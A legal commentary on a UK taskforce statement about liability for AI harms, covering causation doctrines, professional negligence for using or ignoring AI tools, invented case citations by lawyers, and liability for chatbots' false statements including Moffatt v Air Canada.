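The leading case is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker developed a lung disease from silica dust produced by a hammer and by grinding machines. His employer was at fault only for the dust from the grinders, because it had not kept their extraction system clear. He could not show that he would have stayed healthy without that dust. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because the grinders had contributed more than a negligible amount. The Law Society of Ireland's *Untangling the threads* quotes Lord Reid as saying that what counts as material "must be a question of degree".

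In the taskforce's AI example, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise it, two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. As summarised, the example does not show why the looser test is needed. If the threshold is 100 units and each plant discharges 60, removing either plant's discharge would have kept the pollution below the threshold, so each satisfies the but-for test.

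The result changes if there are three plants, each discharging 60 units, for a total of 180. Removing any one leaves 120, which is still too much, so each operator can say that its waste made no difference. Yet no plant could have exceeded the threshold alone. Only a looser test prevents all three from escaping liability. The same could happen if three companies' AI agents overloaded a hospital's booking system, and nobody would need to know why the agents behaved as they did.

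According to Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve, the taskforce says that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed material contribution as a general principle. Neither firm names the decision, but it is probably *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), which concerned businesses' insurance claims for pandemic losses. The court gave the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary or sufficient, but it still seems right to call each one a cause. This closely matches Mishcon de Reya's description of the taskforce's principle, that no contribution was "necessary or sufficient". If the decision is *Arch*, it helps claimants less than it first appears to, because the court was interpreting insurance policies and a defendant in negligence can argue that the reasoning applies only to them.

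Clyde & Co quotes the taskforce as seeing "no reason in principle" why courts cannot apply the material contribution test to AI, but a recent Court of Appeal case, *Misa Zgonec-Rozej & Ors v Dr Stephen Pereira* (2025), shows how limited its use would be. The family of John Jones, a barrister who died while a voluntary patient at a private hospital, sued his psychiatrist. The Law Gazette reports that the psychiatrist had gone on three weeks' leave without telling Jones. According to LexisNexis's summary of the court's guidance, even when an injury clearly has many causes, a judge must first try to decide the case on the but-for test, and can turn to material contribution only if that is impossible. A claimant therefore cannot skip the but-for test by pointing out that AI is opaque.

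*Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023) sets another limit. Mr Holmes developed Parkinson's disease after exposure to a solvent at work. The trial judge found for him, but the Court of Appeal allowed the employer's appeal, as ICLR records. Material contribution can apply to a disease that a person either has or does not have, but Mr Holmes had shown only that the solvent increased the risk of the disease. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith imagined a patient who becomes ill once he has lost 70 of 100 units of brain cells. If the solvent destroyed 35 of those units, it contributed to the illness. Evidence that exposed workers fall ill more often does not show that the solvent contributed to Mr Holmes's illness in this way.

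The patient with the faulty scan-reading tool has the same problem. A rise from 10 misses to 15 shows that the fault increased her risk, but she cannot prove that it contributed to her own missed diagnosis without evidence about her scan.

The lawyers who summarise the statement disagree on what the test requires. Mandagere says it applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have happened without their combined conduct. Mills & Reeve write of harm that "would have occurred in any event", but they cannot mean this literally, because defendants would not be liable if their combined conduct made no difference. In *Bonnington*, there was only one wrongdoer, and some of the dust was nobody's fault. If courts follow *Bonnington*, a claimant could use the test where a developer's carelessness combined with something that was nobody's fault, such as a poor-quality image.

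### The *Fairchild* exception

The rule most favourable to claimants comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), an asbestos case in which claimants needed to show only that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. If the rule applied to the scan-reading tool, five extra misses in every 100 could be enough for the patient to win.

The taskforce suggests that a court might treat AI in a similar way because of the "scientific impossibility" of showing what would have happened without the breach. This approach faces several obstacles.

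The *Fairchild* exception applies only if proving causation is actually impossible. In *Fairchild*, no amount of money or evidence could have identified the employer responsible. If an expert can rerun the patient's scan on the old version of the AI system, the patient must have that done, even if it is expensive, and cannot fall back on the exception if the result doesn't help her. Better research into AI will therefore narrow the exception.

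The possible causes also have to be similar. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused his blindness. The House of Lords would not treat the doctors as liable simply because they had added a fifth possible cause, and the judges in *Fairchild* approved that result. When an AI product fails, the possible causes might be the laboratory's training data, the application developer's instructions to the model and the hospital's settings. That looks more like *Wilsher* than *Fairchild*, where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos.

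A&O Shearman notes that no court has applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although some people argue that it should apply more widely. A company that loses money because of an opaque trading system would have to persuade a court to extend *Fairchild* to financial loss.

A decision earlier in 2026 suggests that judges are reluctant to extend the exception, even for deaths. In *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State*, relatives of care home residents who died after catching Covid in early 2020 sued over government guidance that let patients enter care homes without isolation. They relied on *Bonnington* and *Holmes* to argue that the breaches had materially increased the risk of infection. Browne Jacobson's *Rehman v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* reports that Master Davison required them to meet the ordinary but-for standard. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary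 of State for Health and Social Care* adds that the Covid part of the claims ended without a trial because it fell outside *Fairchild*'s "narrow remit". A master is a junior judge whose decision does not bind other courts. But the source of an infection is often as hard to prove as the cause of a neural network's failure, and Master Davison did not relax the standard because of that difficulty.

Even a successful claimant might not recover her full loss. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that a defendant who is liable under *Fairchild* pays only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that within months, but only for mesothelioma. If the patient's loss is £300,000 and the fault accounts for a third of the risk, she would presumably get £100,000. That seems fairer than all or nothing, but a judge would have good reason to hesitate before awarding it, because it is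 very close to the compensation for a lost chance that the House of Lords refused in *Gregg v Scott*.

### Intervening acts and what a system learns

Even if the breach made a difference, the defendant can argue that a later event, known as an intervening act, broke the chain of causation between the breach and the loss. An intervening act is usually an extraordinary natural event or another person's free and deliberate choice, such as a knife buyer's decision to commit murder.

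The taskforce accepted in paragraph 115 of the January draft that a foundation model's output does not fit neatly into either category. APIL agreed, but feared a "justice gap" if courts nevertheless treated a system's learned behaviour as an intervening act.

In the final statement, the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. Mandagere reports its reasoning that a child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a boy of nearly four wandered out of his nursery school onto a busy road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The council was liable to the driver's widow because small children wander and it should have made it harder for the boy to get out. By the same reasoning, a company that leaves an AI agent unsupervised would struggle to argue that the agent's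 own actions broke the chain of causation.

A parent is liable for what a child does only if the parent was careless, so the comparison does not make developers strictly liable.

The timing of the learning also matters, because an intervening act has to come after the breach. If a scan-reading tool learned during training to ignore small shadows, the flaw already existed when the developer carelessly released the tool, so it cannot be an intervening act. The fact that nobody programmed the flaw is relevant to whether the developer was careless, but it doesn't change the order of events.

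APIL's worry is more realistic for a system that keeps learning after its release. Suppose the tool learns from corrections by a hospital's radiologists, and tired radiologists teach it to ignore small shadows. The developer could blame the hospital. That argument should fail if the developer designed the tool to learn from users, since some users will obviously be careless, but it is more likely to succeed if the hospital had switched off a safeguard against bad corrections.

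Later carelessness by another person does not usually break the chain of causation. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), a family doctor was slow to refer a baby with an infection, and the hospital then gave her poor treatment. The Court of Appeal held the doctor's practice liable for her permanent injury despite the hospital's mistakes. On that reasoning, a developer whose carelessness causes its tool to miss a tumour would normally remain liable even if a radiologist should have noticed it.

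### Whether the final statement answers APIL

APIL's main objection was that the taskforce had predicted how the law might develop, when claimants needed a rule. It quoted the taskforce's view that, where evidence is difficult, "the law may well recognise this" and approach factual causation differently, but that whether it would do so for AI "remains to be seen". APIL wanted clear judicial direction on errors without obvious human fault, such as those caused by biased training data.

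The final version is better on the law. Whittaker points to the additional methods that the drafters offer courts, and one of these, material contribution, gives claimants an argument where several careless businesses combine to cause harm. But it does little for APIL's typical client, who has one injury, one opaque system and hardly any evidence. *Fairchild* is still the possible solution for her, and on that the taskforce says only that opacity "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way".

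The legal statement could hardly have gone further, because no court has decided the point and the statement cannot change the law. But APIL's practical objection remains, since a solicitor deciding whether to take on a case cannot rely on "might". For now, the patient's best evidence is the result of running her scan again on the version of the tool that should have read it.

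## When professionals are negligent for using AI or for not using it

If an AI tool misreads a patient's scan, she may find it easiest to sue the radiologist, who clearly owed her a duty of care, but she still has to show that the radiologist was careless. The taskforce applies the ordinary law of professional negligence and concludes that a professional can be liable for using AI badly and, more controversially, for not using it at all.

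### The test for professional negligence

The test for professional negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when a doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely and others thought them too risky. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. Courts apply the same test to other professions.

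Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) the House of Lords added a requirement that the professional opinion withstand logical analysis. A judge can therefore reject a practice that experts defend but cannot justify. The Lords expected judges to do this rarely, and in *Bolitho* they accepted the hospital's expert evidence.

Courts judge a professional by what the profession knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. The hospital was not liable because nobody knew of that danger when the operations took place in 1947. By 1954, a doctor who ignored it would have been negligent.

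According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce says in paragraph 62 of its final statement that a court will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional should have done, and that the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific".

Following common practice is not a complete defence to negligence. In Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*, Caroline Hearn warns that even a widespread market practice may fall below the required standard. One did in *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984). Solicitors in Hong Kong routinely handed over a lender's money in return for a promise to deliver the property documents later. When one seller's solicitor disappeared with the money, the Privy Council held the lender's solicitors liable because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. If most surveyors start pasting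 AI valuations into reports unread, a court could treat them similarly.

### Careless use

The taskforce is firmer about some failures than others, as A&O Shearman and Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* report:

| Failure | The taskforce's view |
|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable model | May be negligent |
| Skipping due diligence, especially on a new system or an untested provider | Likely to be a breach |
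| Failing to test or validate outputs | May be negligent |
| Not telling the client where AI was used | May be a breach |
| Putting a client's confidential information into an insecure system | Highly likely to be a breach |
| Exercising no oversight of the outputs | Likely to be negligent |

Professionals must also understand an AI tool well enough to explain to clients, at least broadly, how it works. Few people can say why a neural network gave a particular answer, so this presumably means knowing what the tool is for, how it was tested and where it tends to fail.

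Most of these failures are easier to prove than a fault inside the model. Suppose an accountant sorts clients' expenses for tax using a tool that its developer tested only on American returns. If ten minutes with the documentation would have revealed this, a client can prove the accountant's breach without knowing why the tool misclassified an expense.

Proving loss may be harder. If a solicitor pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot and nobody ever sees it, the client has no loss to claim for in negligence, though the solicitor's regulator may still act. A client who was not told that AI was being used has to show that she would have refused it and done better as a result. Disclosure gives the professional little protection. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* points out that it does not excuse choosing the wrong tool or supervising it carelessly.

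Doctors face a stricter rule than *Bolam* on what they must tell patients about risk. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), they have had to disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would consider significant. That could include a known weakness in a scan-reading tool, particularly if a human could have read the scan instead.

The duty of oversight has a practical limit. One reason the taskforce gives for using AI is that some jobs are too big for people, such as looking for fraud among millions of transactions. An auditor who uses AI for that reason cannot check every output, so oversight has to mean less than a full check, such as reviewing a random sample and everything the tool flags.

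Clyde & Co notes that the taskforce's call for human oversight may be hard to reconcile with tools that are more accurate than clinicians at a specific task. A radiologist who overrules such a tool will sometimes reject a correct answer. Her best protection is a record of her reasons. The firm advises clinicians to note why they used a chatbot, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer.

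### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent legal authorities, and the courts have already dealt with cases in which lawyers put these in court documents without checking that they existed.

The leading English decision is *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against Haringey council. She denied using AI to find them. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

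The High Court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but chose not to start proceedings. It referred both lawyers to their regulators. The problem has continued despite the warning, and in November 2025 the Upper Tribunal (2025) dealt with two immigration cases in which lawyers had cited false cases. It said that lawyers who do this breach their professional obligations.

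These decisions concern lawyers' duties to the court and are not rulings on negligence, but the same conduct can breach both duties. According to Hughes-Williams and Brain, in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms – lessons for professionals* (2026), the taskforce gives the example of a barrister who leaves invented authorities in her submissions, which breaches her duty of care and may also put her in contempt.

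Failing to check that a cited case exists must be negligent, since anyone can look up a citation in a minute or two and no responsible body of barristers would defend skipping the check. But a client who would have lost anyway has suffered little or no loss. *Ayinde* is less useful when a chatbot cites a real case but subtly misdescribes it, because that error is harder to catch. A court would then have to decide how closely a careful lawyer should have read the judgment.

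### Professional rules as a yardstick

Courts look at a profession's own rules when deciding what a reasonable member would have done. A breach of those rules is evidence of negligence, but not conclusive proof.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has one of the most detailed sets of professional rules on AI. Its standard on the responsible use of AI took effect in March 2026 and applies where AI materially affects a surveyor's service. Surveyors must understand the basic types of AI and how they fail. Their firms must investigate a system before adopting it and keep a register of its risks. Surveyors must record in writing whether they think an output is reliable, and tell clients in advance when they will use AI. Where a system produces outputs in bulk, firms can check random samples, which would be a sensible approach for auditors too.

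Much of this matches the taskforce's list, but it is easier to apply. A homeowner who sues over a botched AI valuation can ask for the surveyor's written assessment of the output. If there isn't one, her expert can cite a specific rule. Hughes-Williams and Brain also mention guidance from the regulators of solicitors, barristers and financial firms. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice and warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*.

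Rules of this kind mostly cover how professionals can use AI carefully and rarely cover when they must use it, so they are much less helpful on the taskforce's most disputed claim.

### Liability for not using AI

The taskforce says that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI where a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it. It reasons that AI is a tool, and that the question of whether to use it is "no different from that which arises in respect of any other tool". For example, a surgeon who refused to look at an available X-ray before operating could be negligent.

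Hughes-Williams and Brain trace the idea to a speech that Vos gave in March 2024, before the statement. Vos has also described two schools of thought among lawyers. One would allow AI only with the greatest caution, while the other expects clients to stop paying people for work that machines can do.

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the taskforce's three examples:

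- a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours and was available at a reasonable cost
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, when people could not practically review them all
- a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

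The solicitor who reviews documents by hand is the closest to being liable today. The taskforce places her in the Business and Property Courts. Under the rules there, parties should already consider technology-assisted review, and explain why if they reject it for more than about 50,000 documents. The High Court approved such software for a case with over three million documents in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016). The loss is also simple to calculate. If manual review cost the client £480,000 and a tool would have done it equally well for £100,000, the client overpaid by £380,000. Hearn, writing about the January draft, expects many clients to resolve the issue by refusing to pay for slow manual review. She thinks a claim that AI would have found a document that changed the outcome is still highly speculative.

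The NHS radiologist's case is harder because she does not usually choose or buy her department's software, so the condition about reasonable cost applies to her employer. Courts are also reluctant to tell public hospitals how to spend limited budgets. A claim against the radiologist is more realistic if the hospital already has the tool and she ignores it.

*Bolam* would still protect her if a responsible body of radiologists also worked without the tool. The patient would then have to rely on *Bolitho*, which appears to be the basis for the taskforce's example. Clyde & Co reads the example as covering a decision not to use AI when that decision fails logical analysis. The radiologist might reply that nobody had tested the tool on her hospital's scanners, or that it raised too many false alarms. Either would be a logical reason if true. A preference for doing the work herself would not be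 a logical reason if the tool reliably found tumours that she missed.

A&O Shearman objects that where several tools are suitable, the choice should be left to the professional's judgement. The firm infers from the radiologist example that liability will probably arise only when the choice could make a major difference to the outcome, though it accepts that the difference is smaller in the other examples. I think this narrows the taskforce's claim without contradicting it. Professional judgement can justify a choice between methods that are about equally safe, but it is a poor justification if a radiologist cannot explain why she chose a method that misses more cancers.

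### APIL's threshold

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) called the radiologist "an overly simplistic example" in its response to the draft. It argued that a tool becomes the required standard only when clinical guidelines recommend it, authoritative bodies such as the medical royal colleges support it, and large studies show its benefit. Until then, APIL said, not using cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent.

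The objection is more persuasive because APIL's members would gain from a new way to sue radiologists.

The case law partly supports them. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient lost the use of an arm because of how an anaesthetist had positioned it during an operation. An article in *The Lancet* had warned of the danger six months earlier, but the anaesthetist had not read it. The Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent, because a doctor cannot be expected to read every new article. Lord Justice Denning added that a doctor might be negligent if he ignored a series of warnings and the recommendation had become well known.

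But APIL's conditions are stricter than the law if all three must always be met. The solicitors in *Edward Wong* were negligent although their profession had no rule against what they did. The American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is a closer example. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the owner was still liable. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. An English judge would need much more persuading to say that of radiologists, since buying and testing medical software is far harder than installing a radio on a tug.

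The taskforce seems to have changed little in response. It kept the radiologist example, which is in paragraph 62 of the draft and paragraph 67 of the final statement. Mills & Reeve report that the final version puts more emphasis on due diligence, validation and changing professional standards, all of which mainly concern using AI carefully. Mishcon de Reya does not list failure to use AI among the main additions.

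The final text says the question will depend on professional bodies' rules or guidance "(if any)" and on expert evidence. The reference to rules and guidance moves closer to APIL's position, but "(if any)" implies that a court could find negligence without any guidance. The condition that the system be "extremely effective" partly serves the same purpose as APIL's large studies, because it would be hard to prove without them. The taskforce still does not say how much evidence would be enough.

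### How close medicine is to the threshold

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* on 22 October, gives results for its system MAI-DxO, which worked through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. Physicians scored 36 per cent with reference materials and 22 per cent without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

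The physicians' higher score with references partly answers the objection in *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) that the 2025 version of the study denied doctors textbooks and other ordinary resources. But the doctors were still generalists working alone, whereas a real generalist would refer a baffling patient to a specialist. The cases came from a journal that published them because they were difficult, so the study provides little evidence of how often the system would alarm a patient with an ordinary headache. Nobody in the simulation received treatment, so the study could not measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans a hospital study with real patients.

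The 83 per cent figure is also easy to misuse in court. Courts applying *Bolam* compare a doctor with other doctors. If physicians with textbooks solve only 36 per cent of these cases, a physician who gets one wrong is in the majority, and her error does not show carelessness. The 83 per cent figure is relevant only to whether she should have consulted the system.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, tested an OpenAI model on actual emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's advice did not affect their care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises clinicians to treat such models as an aid until researchers have tested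 them on new patients as they arrive.

Breast screening has evidence of that kind. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones. The final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, were good:

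| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women in both groups, and the AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its main aim of showing that AI did not lead to more of these cancers.

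This is the large study that APIL wanted, but it covers only one task and one way of using AI. The guidelines lag behind the evidence. In February 2025 the UK government announced its own trial of AI in breast screening, with nearly 700,000 women. A radiologist can hardly be negligent for not using a method that the health service is still testing. For X-rays of possible fractures, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, said in January 2025 that hospitals could use four AI tools while researchers gathered more evidence. That permission did not make the tools standard practice.

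Even when screening with AI becomes standard, a patient will have trouble proving causation. On the Swedish figures, ordinary screening misses 26.2 of every 100 cancers and screening with AI misses 19.5. If a hospital carelessly failed to use AI and missed a patient's cancer, the chance that AI would have caught it is (26.2 − 19.5)/26.2, or about 26 per cent. As with the faulty update, this figure is a minimum, but it is too low to prove causation on its own. Running her stored mammogram through the tool would provide better evidence, but she would also need to show that a radiologist would have acted on the result.

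### How insurers are responding

Professionals usually buy professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a client sues them for negligence. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", where a policy doesn't make clear whether it covers losses from AI-assisted decisions. Browne Jacobson advises insurers to review their policy wording and how much of this risk they want to take on. Hughes-Williams and Brain expect underwriters to ask firms how they govern and audit their use of AI.

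Insurers and brokers are already worried. Everywhen's research identified AI mistakes as the biggest professional indemnity risk facing businesses, according to Actuarial Post's *AI overtakes traditional concerns as the biggest PI risk*. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, writes that underwriters of lawyers' insurance in the United States have reported rising losses as the profession adopts AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through American liability policies, including professional ones.

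English solicitors have some protection from that trend because their regulator sets minimum terms for their insurance and allows only listed exclusions. An insurer worried about a firm's use of AI is therefore more likely to raise the price or refuse to insure the firm. Other professions may have less protection.

If exclusions do spread, their wording could give professionals a financial reason to delay using AI, even though the taskforce wants them to adopt tools that a competent colleague would use. A policy that excludes claims "arising from the use of AI" would probably still cover a claim for failing to use it. An auditor with that policy would be insured if she ignored a good fraud-detection tool but not if she used it and made a mistake.

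## Who answers for false statements by chatbots

A chatbot has no legal personality, so the law cannot treat it as the maker of a statement. Someone who loses money or reputation because of a chatbot's output has to show that the statement is legally attributable to a person or company. That might be the business that put the chatbot on its website, the developer, or someone who passed the output on.

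The taskforce considers three claims. Negligent misstatement is for people who relied on false information given carelessly, and deceit is for people who were misled dishonestly or recklessly. Defamation is for people whose reputation a statement has damaged.

### Negligent misstatement

The claim comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference. The client went into liquidation and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who carelessly gives information can be liable for purely financial loss if he has assumed responsibility for the information. The agency still lost its case, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility".

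A claimant has to prove five things:

1. The defendant made the statement, adopted it, or had someone else make it on his behalf.
2. He assumed responsibility to the claimant for its accuracy, which gives rise to a duty of care.
3. The statement was false because he failed to take reasonable care.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. Her reliance caused the loss.

Suppose the chatbot on a pension company's website tells a saver that she can withdraw £20,000 tax-free. She does so and gets a £4,000 tax bill. The taskforce thinks a court would probably treat the chatbot's answer as the company's own. Slaughter and May explain that a business may be representing that the information and facilities on its website, including chatbots, have its authority.

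The taskforce reasoned more tentatively in its January draft. According to HSF Kramer, it saw little difficulty in attributing a chatbot's answers to a company that had fixed them in advance or presented the chatbot as an authorised representative. It suggested that a chatbot that composes its own answers might be better compared to someone who passes on information from another source.

In *Webster v Liddington* (2014), clinicians gave patients a manufacturer's brochures about a cosmetic treatment grown from the patients' own cells. The brochures did not reveal that the treatment also contained traces of calf serum. The English Court of Appeal held the clinicians responsible for what the brochures said, although they had not written them. The pension company is in a similar position if it rents its chatbot from a supplier, because it offers the answers as part of its own service. But someone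 who forwards an answer to a friend, says it came from an AI and has no view on whether it is right probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

### Why the developer is usually not the speaker

The taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to regard the developer of a model or application as making a statement to the chatbot's users. To be liable to a pension saver for a chatbot's false statement, the developer would also have to owe the saver a duty of care. In the draft, the taskforce said that a developer will generally need to know that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose. A firm that builds a chatbot to answer pension questions knows this, and it does not need to know who the individual savers are. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that anyone uses it for pensions.

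This is less convincing when the saver puts her question directly to a developer's own general-purpose chatbot. No other business is involved, so the answer is either the developer's statement or nobody's. She will have agreed to the developer's terms, which may decide the matter. But Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* contains an argument that a provider who markets an "intelligent assistant" should be responsible for giving information as good as a human secretary's. Mary Young, a solicitor at Kingsley Napley, thinks the traditional rules on misrepresentation are hard to apply to large language models, according to New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount*.

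Even in a claim against the pension company, the saver must prove carelessness, and a wrong answer alone does not prove it. The taskforce would look at the decisions people made in designing, testing and deploying the chatbot. She has a good case if the company never updated the chatbot after a change in tax rules, but she may lose if it tested the chatbot thoroughly and the error was rare.

It must also have been reasonable for the user to rely on the answer. In the draft, the taskforce listed factors a court might consider, including how the company marketed the chatbot, whether it was meant for consumers or professionals, and what people expected of such tools at the time. The user's questions matter too, because they influence the output and may show what she understood.

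### What a disclaimer can do

Heller avoided liability with a disclaimer, and businesses want to use disclaimers to avoid liability for what their chatbots say. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise them to tell users that the chatbot runs on AI, that its output may be wrong and that its views are not the organisation's. A&O Shearman report the taskforce's view that a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it.

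A disclaimer like this can defeat the claim by showing that the company never assumed responsibility, or by making the saver's reliance unreasonable. But the provider may still be making implied statements about the tool, such as that somebody has tested it. A company that warns of "occasional errors" when it knows that a third of the tax answers are wrong has arguably misdescribed its product.

The courts can also refuse to uphold a disclaimer. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer. He had missed an unsupported chimney, which later fell through the roof. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable, because he knew that buyers of such houses relied on the lender's valuation and could rarely afford their own. Parliament has since moved the rules for consumers into the Consumer Rights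 Act 2015, under which a disclaimer must be fair.

A pension company that closes its telephone line and directs savers to a chatbot seems to be in a similar position to that surveyor. It wants savers to rely on the chatbot's answers because that saves money, so a judge is unlikely to give much weight to small print telling them not to. A specific warning beside the answer, telling the saver to confirm the tax position before withdrawing anything, would be much more useful to both the saver and the company.

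### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a company's chatbot is Canadian. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

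In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded damages of C$650.88. The elements it applied, as listed by Pinsent Masons, are essentially those of *Hedley Byrne*. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

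In its draft, the taskforce mentioned this case but thought more analysis was needed before anyone could say whether an English court would agree with the decision. Lawyers' accounts of the final statement do not mention the case. In the final statement, the taskforce reaches much the same result through its own reasoning about what a business authorises on its website.

That caution is sensible, because the tribunal hears small claims and its decisions bind nobody else. But the result is hard to dispute. Matthew Hoyle, in an exchange with Enman-Beech (2024) on a lawyers' mailing list, saw no difference between a chatbot that gives incorrect answers and an FAQ page that a software error has made wrong. Enman-Beech suggested an alternative argument, that fine print contradicting the chatbot's answer might not form part of the customer's contract.

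The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but it did not examine how the chatbot was built or tested. DLA Piper (2026) discusses a Canadian ruling and a German one that was under appeal, and suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. English law has not gone that far, and the taskforce's emphasis on careless design and testing points away from strict liability.

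But an English customer in Moffatt's position might not need to prove carelessness. He bought a ticket from the company whose chatbot misled him, so he could use the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which requires the company to prove that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. Nobody at an airline has a belief about a particular chatbot answer. A court might accept a belief that the chatbot was generally reliable, but the Act's wording favours the customer. The pension saver cannot use the Act, because the false answer did not lead her to make a contract with the company.

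### Deceit

Deceit requires more than carelessness. The claimant must prove that the defendant made a false statement and knew it was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. He must also have intended her to act on it, and she must have done so and suffered loss. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tram company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The statement was false, but the House of Lords held that the directors were not liable because they had honestly believed it.

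Nobody at a company normally reads a chatbot's answer before the customer does, so the taskforce looks at what people decided beforehand. As Freshfields quotes the statement, the developer or user must have intended the false output or been "reckless about whether it was true or false", and must have intended someone to believe it. According to A&O Shearman, nobody needs to have reviewed the particular output if people were sufficiently involved in the chatbot's parameters, objectives or deployment.

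A used-car dealer commits deceit if he instructs a chatbot to tell every buyer that the car has had one previous owner, knowing that this is often false, even if he never reads the conversations. If he instead instructs it to say whatever will close the sale, and does not give it the cars' records, he cannot know which false statements it will make. But he plainly does not care whether what it says is true, so a court could find him reckless.

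An ordinary dealer whose chatbot occasionally invents a service history is not dishonest, even if he knows chatbots sometimes make mistakes. His position gets worse if he leaves the chatbot running after customers repeatedly complain about invented histories.

The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how a court can look for a state of mind behind software. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, the Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew and believed from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. Mandagere reports that the taskforce cites the case on how to judge reasonable care in machine learning, but it is at least as relevant to deceit. The comparison is imperfect because those programs followed fixed rules, so their author could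 work out what they would do. The dealer who puts sales above everything else cannot work out what his chatbot will say, so a claim against him would depend on recklessness.

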